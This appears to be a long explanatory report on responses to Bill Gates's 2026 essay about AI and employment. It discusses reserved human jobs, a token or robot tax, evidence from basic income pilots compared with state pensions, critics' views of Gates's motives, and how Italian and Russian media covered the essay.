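Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government expects about 765,000 openings for them every year until 2034. That number includes jobs that people have left, so it is evidence of high turnover, not a forecast of 765,000 unfilled posts. But about a third of home care aides are immigrants, and Etzioni fears that stricter immigration enforcement will reduce the supply. If there are too few carers and the law forbids robots to fill the gap, he writes, the rule "reserves care for the families who can outbid everyone else".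 Gates's father had round-the-clock care because his family could pay for it.

Gates partly allows for this with his example of Japan, which may welcome robot carers. By Etzioni's account, the United States might have to make the same choice. Gates could reply that AI will soon put so many people out of work that carers will be easy to find. In 2017, both men hoped that displaced workers would move into care. But that reply is hard to reconcile with Gates's own doubts about sending a 55-year-old construction worker into elder care.

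Etzioni would rather use machines for the hours that nobody is paid to cover. He describes Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone on the coast of Washington State and has an AI companion called ElliQ. It talks to her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. Etzioni discloses that he sits on ElliQ's board, so he has an interest in the argument. Still, ElliQ isn't taking a carer's job if no carer would have been there. A law could protect carers' jobs and still allow ElliQ, but keeping AI out of elderly care altogether would leave Worrell alone for longer.

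Etzioni also wants the government to top up the pay of displaced workers who move into lower-paid jobs, which he thinks would do more good than protecting a job title. Higher pay should attract more carers without giving care homes an extra reason to buy robots, because the government would cover the difference. But the subsidy would not stop a care home from switching if a robot became much cheaper than even a badly paid carer. Keeping the human care he agrees is worth keeping might then require the kind of rule he wants to avoid.

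## What can pensioners tell us about life without paid work?

A universal basic income (UBI), paid without a means test or work requirement, would leave displaced bricklayers with money but no job. Stephen Bush, a Financial Times columnist, thinks we can already see how people live that way, because millions of pensioners do. He cites their experience to argue that Gates is right about reserving jobs for people.

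Early in 2026, Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said the government was considering a universal basic income for workers in industries that AI threatens (Fortune, 2026).

### Bush's argument

Singapore's Business Times printed the column on 1 September as *A real-world trial for work in the age of AI* (Bush, 2026). Bush opens by saying that earlier technologies destroyed "jobs" but not "work", because they created at least as many openings as they closed. AI may do the same, he writes, or "maybe not". If AI speeds up research on robots, even jobs that look safe today could disappear. He mentions two responses: Gates's reserved jobs and a life of leisure on UBI.

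The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan ran the column in Arabic two days later, in its Financial Times section, as *هل بعد الرغد يبحث الإنسان عن عمل؟* (Bush, 2026). The headline means roughly "Will people who live in comfort still look for work?" The rest of his argument is paraphrased here from the Arabic.

Bush complains that people talk about universal basic income as if nobody had seriously tested it, or as if a few failed experiments were the only evidence. He says most of the experiments weren't universal or basic, and some of the payments barely count as an income. He thinks the state pension is a better test, since it is essentially an unconditional payment to the old.

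He leaves out pensioners who work because they can't afford to stop. He says few of the others sit around enjoying the state's generosity. A small number keep a paid job because they like it or want the company. Many more do unpaid work that somebody would otherwise have to pay for, such as looking after children, running residents' associations, sitting as magistrates or guiding visitors round museums. Some pensioners enjoy themselves, while others spend their days in the murkier parts of the internet and drift into extreme politics.

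Bush adds that losing voluntary work can hurt people as badly as losing a paid job. So people who lose their jobs to machines will need something to do, paid or unpaid, as well as replacement income. He worries most about the young. People of any age can adopt extreme ideas, but he thinks the young are more likely to pursue them violently.

Bush therefore concludes that Gates is right to defend reserved jobs. Most people who support a minimum wage or limits on unfair dismissal know that these rules cost the economy something and think the security is worth it. Bush expects politics in the age of AI to centre on the same kind of trade-off, between the wealth machines produce and the benefits people get from working.

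### Is a pension really a basic income?

Bush's joke about the trials is mostly fair. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. On average, the pilots paid selected groups of people $616 a month for about 18 months. Hardly anyone could live on that, and it would be rash to give up a career for money that stops in a year and a half. Thirty pilots had fewer than 100 recipients. Many pilots lost touch with a large share of their participants, so the people who answered the final survey may not have been typical.

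The results also seem to depend on the size of the pilot. Across the 30 randomised pilots that published employment results, the share of recipients in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest it fell by 3.2 points. Corinth and Mayhew, who work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warn against using these results to predict the effects of a permanent national scheme.

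The pension is permanent and national, but it isn't as unconditional as Bush suggests. A British pensioner usually needs at least ten years of National Insurance contributions or credits to receive any of the new state pension, and 35 to receive all of it. *Imagining the End of The Age of Labor*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, points out that American Social Security, unlike a basic income, also depends on having worked. A 22-year-old who never found a job would have no work record. Pensioners can feel that they have earned their money, which may be partly why they are comfortable living on it.

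### Who keeps working after pension age?

The State Pension leads some people to stop paid work. *Economic labour market status of individuals aged 50 and over* (2025), a British government release, reports that 42.1 percent of 65-year-olds were in work in spring 2025, compared with 29.3 percent of 66-year-olds, who had reached State Pension age. These figures compare different people at one time and don't follow anyone into retirement, but earlier figures support the same conclusion. In 2015, when 65-year-olds could claim the pension, 27.5 percent of them worked. The government has since raised the pension age to 66, which the release gives as the likely main reason for the rise to 42.1 percent.

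Three in ten 66-year-olds still work, which is more than Bush's account of a small group who enjoy their jobs would suggest. Some of them presumably need the money. Actuarial Post's *Retirement on hold* reports a survey in which 38 percent of people aged 60 to 65 were working later in life to cover day-to-day bills. Most of them were too young for the pension, so the figure doesn't measure how many people find the pension too small to live on. But it suggests that the people who work from need, whom Bush sets aside, are a large group.

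*Not the retiring types* (2026), a study of people in their 60s by the Standard Life Centre for the Future of Retirement, found that some kept working for other reasons, such as a sense of purpose or human contact, which is close to Bush's description. Even so, about 80 percent of people have retired by 70.

Employment figures can't show whether Bush is right about unpaid work, because someone who watches television all day, a retired magistrate and a grandmother who minds three children every weekday all count as "economically inactive". He gives no figures for volunteering or for pensioners who drift into extreme politics. He needs them more for the second, because a retired man who posts conspiracy theories all day may have believed them for years and only now have the time to post.

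Pensioners also have advantages that a displaced worker would lack. Many have savings or a private pension on top of the state one. They have careers to look back on, their friends are also free on weekdays, and people don't expect them to work.

A 55-year-old construction worker who loses his job to a robot might have less in common with pensioners than with people between 50 and pension age who are not working, training, studying or retired. Centre for Ageing Better's *NETER data hub* counts 2.9 million of them in the UK, about one in five people of that age. They have no accepted name for what they are doing. But 55 percent of them have a long-term illness or disability, and only 11 percent are unemployed in the usual sense of looking for a job. The Institute for Fiscal Studies notes that worsening health can force older people out of work. If people in this group are unhappy, it will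 be hard to tell how much of that comes from not having a job.

### Two trials with younger people

Two large trials, one in the United States and one in Germany, avoid some of these problems because they paid people of working age for three years. Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund the American trial, which OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports its effects on work. The German trial began in 2021, and about 140,000 private donors paid for it, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) covers its effects on work, and *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) covers well-being.

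| | American trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month |
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on low to middling incomes |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | 1,580 people who received no monthly payment |
| In paid work at the start | 58 percent | 94 percent |
| Effect on taking part in paid work | Down 3.9 percentage points | No clear change |
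| Effect on hours | 1 to 2 fewer a week | About 1.3 fewer a week |
| Effect on well-being | Better in the first year, then no different from the comparison group | Better throughout, and still better 18 months after the last payment |

Neither trial supports the fear that people with a guaranteed income will stop working in large numbers. The German result on employment is less reassuring than it looks, because with only 107 recipients the researchers could rule out only changes of more than about five percentage points in either direction. The American fall of 3.9 points is within that range, so the trials may not disagree about employment.

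Neither study gives much support to Bush's picture of busy volunteers. The Americans spent most of their extra time on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. The Germans reported about 1.3 hours of volunteering a week against 0.9 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though they spent over an hour more each week with friends. But working one or two hours less a week doesn't free enough time to run a residents' association. Vivalt told CBS News that extra leisure could be a good result in itself if people value it.

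The difference in well-being is harder to explain. Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments went further because each recipient lived alone and controlled the money, whereas the American households had three people on average. Germany's health insurance and welfare system also cover needs that would have used up part of an American's $1,000. The Germans also mostly kept their jobs, and the researchers cite the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that employment gives people a structure to their day, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and activity, as well as a wage.

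Jahoda's argument is the best support for Bush in this research, but the German trial doesn't test it, because the trial didn't take jobs away from a randomly chosen group. Nearly all the recipients were in work at the start, so the trial shows that money makes life better for people who already have a job, but not whether it makes up for losing one.

The American trial is a little closer, because 42 percent of its participants had no job when it began. But they could still look for one, and many of the people around them went to work. Everyone knew the payments would end after three years, so they had good reason not to abandon a career. If AI removed most of the jobs in a town, people there would have no vacancies to apply for and no career to protect. The trials were also too small to change what employers did. Bernhard and colleagues say the effects of a basic income on a larger scale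 would be harder to predict.

In the early 1930s Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, and found that people borrowed fewer library books even though they had far more time to read. But the villagers were also very poor, having lost most of their income along with their work, so the study has the opposite weakness to the trials. Nobody has yet observed a generation of young people growing up with a secure income and no prospect of a job, the case Bush worries about most.

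### Does this justify reserving jobs?

If Bush is right that people need something to do, his own pensioners have found it, mostly without pay and without any law to keep machines out. A government could take this as a reason to pay everyone a basic income and put more money into museums, youth clubs and other places that use volunteers. A column in the British magazine The New World makes the same comparison to argue for a universal basic income, and calls such schemes "pensions paid early", although it accepts that £1,600 a month for every working-age adult would cost too much. *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI*, an article in Australia's The Strategist, looks forward to a society where "a person's worth is not measured by their economic output".

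Bush could answer that voluntary work isn't safe either. A museum that can replace its paid staff with an AI guide can replace its volunteers too. By his reasoning, Human Reserved should perhaps cover unpaid roles as well as jobs. That would fit better with Gates's suggestion of jury service, which gives people something to do that matters.

Another argument is that the work should be paid. Bryson, the AI ethicist who would rather tax the owners of robots, calls employment "a form of security" in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (Bryson, 2025), because an employer who pays for your skills depends on you. People who live on a basic income depend on the government, and she fears that a government short of money could "just cut off the spigot". The example of British pensioners suggests that cutting payments is harder than it sounds, since pensioners vote in large numbers and politicians are wary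 of touching their pensions. But pensioners paid contributions for decades and can say they are owed the money.

*UBI fans must remember a job is about more than the money*, an earlier Financial Times column, goes further than Bush's in the same newspaper. It argues that having a job is worth something in itself, and that if we had to choose between AI and plentiful employment, "we should switch off the machine". But it also says states shouldn't protect "my job or your job" from technology, only the chance to have a job of some kind. It favours help such as topping up low pay and adapting workplaces for disabled people. This position is hard to reconcile with Gates's temporary protection for bricklayers, unless he is right that they would have no other job to go to.

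Bush's comparison with the minimum wage answers anyone who thinks a policy must be wrong because it is inefficient. Gates says much the same about his tax. But a minimum wage still lets an employer buy a machine, and may even encourage it, while reserving a job for people prevents the employer from using a machine however much it would save.

The cost of the rule therefore grows as machines improve. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and a robot that does the same work costs $15. Reserving the job costs $5 an hour, which customers or taxpayers must pay. If the robot's cost falls to $5, reserving the job costs $15 an hour. Bush says that finding the right balance is what politics is for, but he doesn't say how high a price he would accept. Someone who would gladly pay $5 an hour to keep a person in work might not pay $15.

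## Did Gates's past views, investments and reputation affect the response?

Readers didn't have to trust Gates to check his point that an employer pays $3,825 in payroll tax on a $50,000 wage. But they couldn't easily check his forecast that AI will soon do most tasks better than people, or his account of what AI executives tell him in private, so they had to decide how far to believe him. His critics and interviewers brought up his earlier opinions, his money and his association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

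### How sudden was the change?

Breitbart wrote that Gates "suddenly" argues AI needs to slow down. He had worried about AI for at least 18 months, but his wish for slower progress seems to have been new.

In 2023, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months, but Gates disagreed. Hutchinson compares the new essay with an ABC News interview from that year, in which Gates said it would probably be self-defeating if "you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else". That July, Fortune (2023) quoted his view that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think".

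Gates's position has changed less than it seems. In 2023 he objected to a pause that only some developers would observe. In 2026 he would "likely" support a slowdown only if it covered the whole world. He still sees little point in one country stopping alone, but he now wishes somebody had a workable plan.

Gates was already worried in early 2025 about losing control of AI. He told the interviewer Patrick Collison that young people had four or five "very scary" things to fear, and TechSpot lists control of advanced AI among them, along with nuclear war, climate change and another pandemic. The essay's central claim about work dates from about the same time. Harvard Magazine's *Bill Gates on AI and Innovation* (2025) reports his prediction that intelligence "will be completely free", and contrasts early personal computers, which amplified human abilities, with AI, which could replace them.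 He also talked then about keeping baseball for human players, and athletes were still among his examples of reserved work in August 2026, according to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter.

But he was much calmer about the consequences. He told the Harvard audience that AI was "kind of an extension of the digital revolution". In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, from December 2026, he called it "totally misleading" to expect AI to affect society the way personal computers and the internet did. The two opinions are compatible, since AI can grow out of the internet and still change much more than the internet did, but few people who heard the first would have predicted the second. In mid-2025, according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates on AI's Impact*, he advised young workers to be curious, read and use the latest tools, which is sensible if there will be plenty of jobs for people who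 do.

Gates called his January 2026 annual letter "Optimism with Footnotes". Fortune (2026) printed it in full and noted that he was thinking about how to limit the disruption from AI. In another report on the letter, Fortune said he expected disruption to jobs within five years. His August essay made these concerns, which had been caveats in January, its main subject.

He explains the change mostly in terms of programming. In the New York Times interview, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said that technology had stunned him three times. The first was in 1980, when he saw a screen with windows and icons in place of typed commands. The second was in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders came to his house to show him what became ChatGPT. The third was this year, when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and decided that it was "in a meaningful sense better than I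 am". He told GeekWire that the more he wrote of the essay, the more he felt that "we really need to get our act together here".

This is a reasonable basis for changing one's mind. Gates says he knows more about code than about anything else, so his opinion of a coding tool deserves some weight. It is weaker evidence about how many accountants or bricklayers employers will want in 2035. Programming may be a poor guide to other jobs, since Gates expects cheaper software to create new demand for software.

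Gates has suggested taxing robots since 2017, so neither Claude Code nor panic over the latest models can explain why he proposes the tax. Stan writes that Gates "is repeating himself" on this subject. Gates settled on the tax when he was far more hopeful about where displaced workers would go, so his new forecast didn't lead him to it either.

Since August, Gates has become firmer in wanting slower progress. In the essay, he wrote that his feelings about fast innovation were "more complicated" when it came to AI. In the letter to Congress, published on 4 December, he wrote "With AI, my feelings are different." *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) treats this line as the main change in his outlook. He asked Congress to make companies share safety evaluations with the government before they release their most advanced models. He also wanted a ban on releasing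 sufficiently powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards.

Gates kept both of his ideas about jobs: he still wanted tax laws that favour employing people, and he asked Congress to consider reserving some jobs, including teaching. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists better tracking of the job market and immediate retraining in the same step of Gates's seven-step plan. "Suddenly" therefore fairly describes how his mood changed between January and August 2026, but it describes his policy on jobs poorly.

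### Does he stand to gain?

Gates acknowledges in the essay that he still has deep financial ties to the technology industry. CTV News reports that he promised profits from his investments will go to the Gates Foundation, which plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over the next two decades. AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) quotes his statement that his views "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself".

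The promise answers the charge that Gates wants to get richer, but he still has an interest in how technology companies perform, because his foundation has more to spend on causes he cares about if his investments do well. That interest should make him less keen on a token tax, though. The tax would raise the price of AI, and Microsoft is among the companies racing to sell AI to employers, as the New York Times pointed out. Huang's opposition to the tax suits Nvidia's business. Gates's support for it is a modest reason to think he is sincere, because the tax would probably hurt companies like Microsoft, which made him rich.

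It is harder to tell where his interests lie on safety rules. A compulsory review might cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs Microsoft, so it could protect large companies from new competitors. A sceptic could reasonably worry about this when any wealthy technology investor asks for regulation. Examining how a particular rule treats small companies would address that worry without guessing at Gates's motives.

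Some critics held Gates's money against him. *Bill Gates Joins Regulation Chorus Despite Ties to AI Funding* (Dragu, 2026), published in the right-wing magazine The New American, introduced him as a software tycoon who had "moonlit as an alarmist climatologist and vaccinologist". The "despite" in the headline suggests hypocrisy. Three years earlier, a column in The Washington Times (2023) had used his investments against nearly the opposite position. Gates had just declined to support the six-month AI pause, and the columnist wrote that he "has money more in mind than consequences", citing his financial interest in both AI and vaccines. Critics have therefore brought up his investments both when he opposed restraining AI and when he called for it, but the investments don't show which position was right.

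WPS News' *Bill Gates Is Warning Us About AI* (2026), a post on a small blog, treats Gates's "newfound concern" for workers as suspicious because he spent years arguing for more foreign technology workers and Microsoft outsourced jobs. His record is a fair reason to doubt how much he cares, but it doesn't refute the essay's argument about employers. It may even support that argument, since outsourcing is another case of companies moving work to wherever it costs less.

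AV Club, an entertainment site, mocked Gates but conceded that he "seems to have pretty decent ideas". It said people who aren't extremely wealthy had been raising the same alarm for years, and sarcastically thanked him for joining them with a very long blog post.

Gates had expected some of this. He admitted to the New York Times that he might be a flawed messenger because of his vast wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. A federal court ruled in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly during that time. But he also argued that he was unusually well placed to speak, as an industry insider who no longer has a company to run, and he thought a warning from an "innovation lover" might be more poignant. He has a point, since alarm from someone who has welcomed nearly every new technology for 50 years is more informative than alarm from someone who always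 expects disaster. That is a reason for readers to take the danger more seriously, but it doesn't help them decide whether to tax tokens.

Etzioni called Human Reserved jobs a "privileged" idea because it assumes that enough carers are available. That is a flaw in the plan itself, so the criticism would be just as strong if a poor person had proposed it.

### What executives say in private

Gates told the New York Times that people who understand how good AI is getting are "very worried" in private but won't admit it publicly. He said they tell each other "Hey, man, don't say that," because it could hurt them while they try to raise "the next trillion dollars". The claim spread widely and became exaggerated. TechSpot's *Bill Gates says tech executives are privately terrified of AI* (2026) quotes him accurately but changes "very worried" to "terrified" in the headline.

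He repeated the claim to Axios, naming many leaders of the largest technology companies and AI laboratories, and said, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." He told GeekWire that all the leaders he knows are worried, "which is basically everybody but Elon". This could mean that Musk isn't worried, or only that Gates can't speak for him. The two men are not close. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, which Gates disagreed with, and said around that time that Gates's understanding of AI was "limited".

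The New York Times article includes no reply from any executive. Huang came nearest to a denial when he said that he doesn't "see what he sees", but he was talking about jobs. A denial would have settled little, because an executive who hides his fears to protect a fundraising round would also deny having them. Readers should be careful about relying on the claim, since almost nothing an executive could say would count against it.

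Executives' public statements are easier to check, and they only partly fit Gates's account, since the leaders of at least two big laboratories were not keeping quiet. Four weeks before the essay, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Sam Altman had talked about pacing AI development, and Dario Amodei had been warning about job losses and suggesting a tax on his own company's revenue since 2025. Gates still told Semafor he was shocked to be "sort of the first one" to call the situation insane, a remark that Tech Brew thought Amodei might take issue with. Gates knew about Amodei's warnings. He complained to the New York Times that people were attacking "the person who's the most open about the downsides". By December, he was endorsing published proposals by Amodei and by Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

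Even if Gates is right about the private conversations, it matters what the executives are afraid of. If they fear that someone will use AI to design a disease, that supports his call for compulsory monitoring but not a token tax. His quoted remarks don't separate that fear from a fear of job losses. The people who build AI are also better judges of what it can do than of how many workers a hospital or a building firm will employ in ten years.

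### The questions about Epstein

In January 2026, the US Department of Justice released emails that brought new attention to Gates's contacts with Epstein. The next month Gates withdrew as keynote speaker at an AI summit in India. His foundation told Fortune that he wanted "to ensure the focus remains on the AI summit's key priorities". On 10 June he answered questions from the House Oversight Committee for nearly six hours. GeekWire noted in its report on the essay that he faces no accusation of wrongdoing.

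In *Gates confronts the Epstein questions hanging over his AI push* (Fried, 2026), Axios asked Gates whether the controversy over his association with Epstein could lead people to dismiss his arguments about AI. He came close to saying yes. He recalled that his promotion of personal computers was "somewhat reduced" during Microsoft's antitrust trial, and that his divorce had a similar effect on his work on African health. He called the association with Epstein a "huge mistake", said it had ended in 2014, and explained that he had wanted help raising money for philanthropy. He said people "can just judge me on the record".

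Anderson Cooper raised Gates's relationship with Epstein at the end of the CNN interview on the day the essay came out. Raw Story's *Anderson Cooper gets icy sendoff after asking Bill Gates about Epstein* (2026) reports that Cooper asked how extensive it was and whether Gates had interacted with any of Epstein's victims. Gates answered that they had no "social relationship" and that he "didn't meet any women through him". Cooper also asked whether Gates had known that Epstein was trying to blackmail him. Gates said no, and that Epstein never did.

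Raw Story gave the AI essay one sentence, with no mention of tokens or reserved jobs, and spent the rest of the article on the Epstein exchange. Gates had described this kind of damage to Axios, in which a scandal draws attention away from his subject. Tech Brew also wondered whether people would listen to him, but then set out his proposals without holding Epstein against them.

The main arguments against the proposals were not about Gates himself. Etzioni objected to how a token tax would work, and Huang talked about hiring. Dragu and the Washington Times columnist had reasons for disliking Gates that began with vaccines, long before the Justice Department released the emails.

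Gates's contacts with Epstein might reasonably affect how much a reader trusts his account of what executives tell him privately. His estimate of AI's abilities depends less on trust in him, because other people can test the same models. The contacts have no bearing on whether payroll tax makes robots cheaper than people, or on whether a country can stop builders from cheating.

The scandal didn't keep Gates out of public life for long. He lost a platform in February, but by December he was on stage at an Axios summit and writing to every member of the incoming Congress. The White House may be harder to reach, though anyone else proposing a tax on AI in 2026 would have had the same trouble. When GeekWire asked whether he had taken his ideas to the Trump administration, he sounded bemused and suggested that the reporter tell him whom to approach there.

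## How did Czech, Swedish, Italian and Russian media report the essay?

Italian reports from the week of the essay were mostly about jobs and tax. Russian coverage continued through September and moved from the essay to weapons and Gates's motives. The search found no Czech or Swedish articles, but it consisted of only two queries in Czech and one in Swedish, all in a single news collection, so newspapers in Prague and Stockholm may well have covered the essay.

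Three Italian items and eight Russian ones, from six outlets in Moscow, are also far too few to stand for what either country thinks.

### "The robot doesn't pay contributions"

The Italian news channel Sky TG24 published Andrea Bignami's article *Il robot non paga i contributi* ("The robot doesn't pay contributions") on 31 August 2026. *Contributi* are social insurance payments that both employers and workers make. Bignami restates Gates's point about American payroll tax in terms that Italian employees would recognise.

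Employers in Italy, Russia, Sweden and the Czech Republic have a much bigger tax reason to prefer a machine than American employers do. An American employer pays 7.65 percent on top of the wage, while employers in these four countries pay roughly 30 percent or a little more on an ordinary wage. On a wage of 50,000, that is about 15,000 instead of 3,825. A robot tax that replaced the employer's lost contributions would therefore have to be about four times as heavy as in the United States.

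Sky TG24 gave the article a second title, "tax the robots, not the workers", which suggests replacing taxes on work with taxes on robots. Cutting taxes on work is closer to what Acemoglu and his co-authors recommend than to Gates's plan.

Bignami lists the robot tax first, then the token tax, then the idea of sheltering some trades from AI, "up to 40 percent in the most extreme version". The 40 percent figure comes from Gates's Axios interview, not the essay. Caputo (2026), in *Bill Gates avverte sui rischi dell'IA*, an item on the Italian news aggregator Zazoom, omits the word "extreme" and says Gates proposes reserving up to 40 percent of jobs for human beings and taxing robots and tokens. Caputo is more careful about the forecast, writing that AI could permanently wipe out "many" jobs, where ZeroHedge has "most".

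The financial news site Money.it led with the reserved jobs. Micocci (2026), in *La profezia di Bill Gates sull’AI spaventa il mondo del lavoro*, describes a prophecy that frightens the world of work, and presents as its solution that some professions "will have to be" reserved for humans to avoid mass unemployment. Gates was less firm, offering Human Reserved only as an example of what countries might consider. Avoiding unemployment is also only half of his case for it.

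Bignami calls the essay the darkest thing ever written by "the man who automated the world's offices". It's a good jab, but much of the essay explains why Gates thinks AI is different from earlier automation.

### Reserved table or nature reserve?

"Human Reserved" is hard to translate because Gates took the term from nature reserves. Italian can keep the connection, since a nature reserve is a *riserva naturale*. Micocci writes *riservate agli umani* and Caputo writes *da riservare agli esseri umani*. Bignami's *al riparo dalla AI* ("sheltered from AI") loses the connection. "Sheltered" suits a bricklayer who needs protection until retirement better than it suits a nurse at a deathbed, where Gates is mainly thinking of the patient.

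Open Systems' *Bill Gates proposes taxing AI to save jobs* (2026), an unsigned article from a Russian computing publisher, uses *zarezervirovannye dlya lyudei*, an accurate translation of "reserved for people". The first word is also used for a booked restaurant table. It is unrelated to the Russian word for a nature reserve, *zapovednik*, which is usually a strictly protected area with almost no economic activity.

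The commentator Georgy Bovt chose that second word in *Bill Gates proposes creating a nature reserve for humans* (Bovt, 2026), written for the Moscow business news site BFM.ru on the evening the essay came out. His headline keeps the metaphor that the literal translation misses, but reverses it. Gates compared work to protected land and machines to the builders who must stay out, while Bovt's headline presents people as the endangered species.

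Open Systems had a similar reaction. It praised the idea of keeping carers and teachers human, but said that professions "reserved for people" looked dystopian and rather creepy. It didn't explain why, beyond repeating Gates's own questions about who would choose the jobs and police the choice. Gates wants to protect work partly because it gives people dignity, and one real objection is that a job may give less of it if everyone knows that a machine could do it better and that lawmakers reserved it for people out of kindness. This would hurt a bricklayer more than a carer, because a carer's patients may value having a person look after them.

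### A Russian view of the token tax

Of the Russian articles, the 3 September one in Open Systems discusses policy the most. Open Systems dismisses the reserved jobs as more a rhetorical device than a plan of action and finds the tax much more concrete. It also doubts that Gates, who was famously late to the internet, has only just noticed that AI could be a problem. It suggests he seems frightened that the people who could act expect the market to sort everything out.

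Its main concern about the tax is that tokens don't all cost the same, which it says anyone who uses Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol knows. It also asks how tax law could keep up with new models. The price differences are a serious problem for a fixed charge. If one model costs 50 cents per million tokens and another costs $25, a charge of $1 per million would triple the price of the first and add 4 percent to the second, pushing companies towards the most expensive models. A percentage tax would avoid this by taking the same share of both prices.

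Open Systems also asks whether some tokens would be exempt and whether companies would find loopholes. Gates wants to spare medicine and education, which answers the first question but makes loopholes harder to rule out. The article is less critical of the case for the tax. It repeats his complaint that employers can write off AI as a business expense but doesn't mention that they can write off wages too. It expects millions of voters who fear AI to like the tax, but cites no poll.

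The article doesn't mention Russian taxes, employers or labour shortages, and it quotes no Russian economist or politician. The chatbots it names as replacements for workers are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all American. But the same publisher had reported in an August headline that Russian use of Chinese language models had grown more than elevenfold. A Russian token tax that didn't reach those Chinese companies would miss a fast-growing part of the market. Another August headline said that Russian AI products would get priority in state purchasing. A government that favours its own AI industry might want to tax only foreign tokens. The tax would then be a tariff, and it would do little for a worker whose employer bought Russian software.

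### From the essay to a billion deaths

BFM.ru's *Bill Gates warns of three main risks of AI development* (2026), published the same day as the essay, led with the dangers rather than the tax. Its summary describes the first danger as the loss of some jobs for young employees, which understates Gates's forecast because he included workers of all ages.

The summary above Bovt's commentary has a worse mistake. According to it, Gates sees no effective remedy for the three risks except a universal programme to slow AI down, which he doesn't believe will happen. Gates proposes several other remedies, including one mentioned in the headline directly above the summary. The radio station Govorit Moskva was more accurate that day. Its headline said that Gates had called for AI regulation.

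InoSMI, a website that translates foreign journalism, published *"We are not ready"* (2026), a Russian version of the essay, on 27 August. InoSMI belongs to Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group that also runs the news agency RIA Novosti. InoSMI wrote its own headline and summary, but the rest is a translation and not a Russian judgement of Gates. The summary changed Gates's warning about injustice to one about "social catastrophe", which is vaguer and more frightening.

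New interviews kept Gates in the Russian news during September, though most were about subjects other than the essay. The newspaper Vechernyaya Moskva ("Evening Moscow") published *How Bill Gates feels about AI* (2026) after he announced plans to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. Gates wanted to propose a way to monitor, without harming the technology industry, whether AI can help make biological weapons. The article focused more on what "really" lay behind this apparently noble proposal.

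On 25 September, Govorit Moskva's *Bill Gates on the likelihood of a billion deaths from AI* (2026) reported on Gates's interview with the American broadcaster NBC. According to the short item, Gates was worried about malicious people using the newest AI tools and wanted American lawmakers to impose safety measures and monitoring. The item mentions neither the tax nor the reserved jobs. Five days later, InoSMI translated Ezra Klein's New York Times interview as *"Simply madness"* (2026), with a summary in which Gates calls AI the most dangerous thing humanity has faced.

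Life.ru put the tax in a headline again the same day, with *Bill Gates wants to save the world from AI with a tax on neural networks* (2026). The timing suggests that Klein's interview was the source, but the article describes the token tax, not the tax on a "unit of labour" that Gates suggested to Klein. It also wrongly defines a token as the basic unit of computation in AI. A tax on computation would apply even to a company training a model that nobody had used yet.

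Life.ru presents the token tax as a way to support people who lose their jobs, and omits its other aim of discouraging employers from replacing them. At the rates politicians have proposed, this is a fair description of what the tax would do. The article also correctly says that Gates favours restraint in introducing AI rather than in developing it, a point several American outlets got wrong.

Life.ru attributes the only opinion in its article to Vechernyaya Moskva, which doesn't rule out that Gates is trying to repair his reputation after the Epstein scandal. That might help explain why he gave so many interviews, but it can't explain the robot tax, which he has been suggesting since 2017.

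Life.ru says on its website that Russia's digital ministry supports it financially. That doesn't make it state-owned, and the ownership of Life.ru and the four Moscow outlets other than InoSMI was not checked.

### Did the news agencies shape the coverage?

No shared wording was traced to Agence France-Presse or another agency. Govorit Moskva credits a photograph to TASS, the Russian state news agency, but the credit doesn't show where the text came from. The clearest case of copying is Life.ru, which took both its suspicion about Gates's motives and the phrase about wanting to "save the world from AI" from Vechernyaya Moskva, another Moscow outlet.

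In the table, a dash means that neither the headline nor the summary uses a version of "Human Reserved".

| Language | Outlet or writer, and date | What came first | "Human Reserved" | Where Gates's views came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | None found in two searches | | | |
| Swedish | None found in one search | | | |
| Italian | Caputo, 27 August | 40 percent of jobs | "To be reserved for human beings" | Includes the Axios figure |
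| Italian | Micocci, 27 August | Reserved professions | "Reserved for humans" | Not named in the summary |
| Italian | Sky TG24, 31 August | Robot tax | "Sheltered from AI" | Essay, plus the Axios figure |
| Russian | BFM.ru, 26 August | Three risks | – | Essay |
| Russian | Bovt, 26 August | Reserve for humans | "Nature reserve for humans" | Essay |
| Russian | InoSMI, 27 August | Lack of preparation | – | Essay, in translation |
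| Russian | Open Systems, 3 September | Tax on AI | "Reserved for people" | Essay |
| Russian | Vechernyaya Moskva, September | Planned meeting with Xi | – | Gates's public remarks |
| Russian | Govorit Moskva, 25 September | A billion deaths | – | NBC interview |
| Russian | InoSMI, 30 September | AI as the greatest danger | – | New York Times interview, in translation |
| Russian | Life.ru, 30 September | Token tax | – | Not named, apart from Vechernyaya Moskva's commentary |

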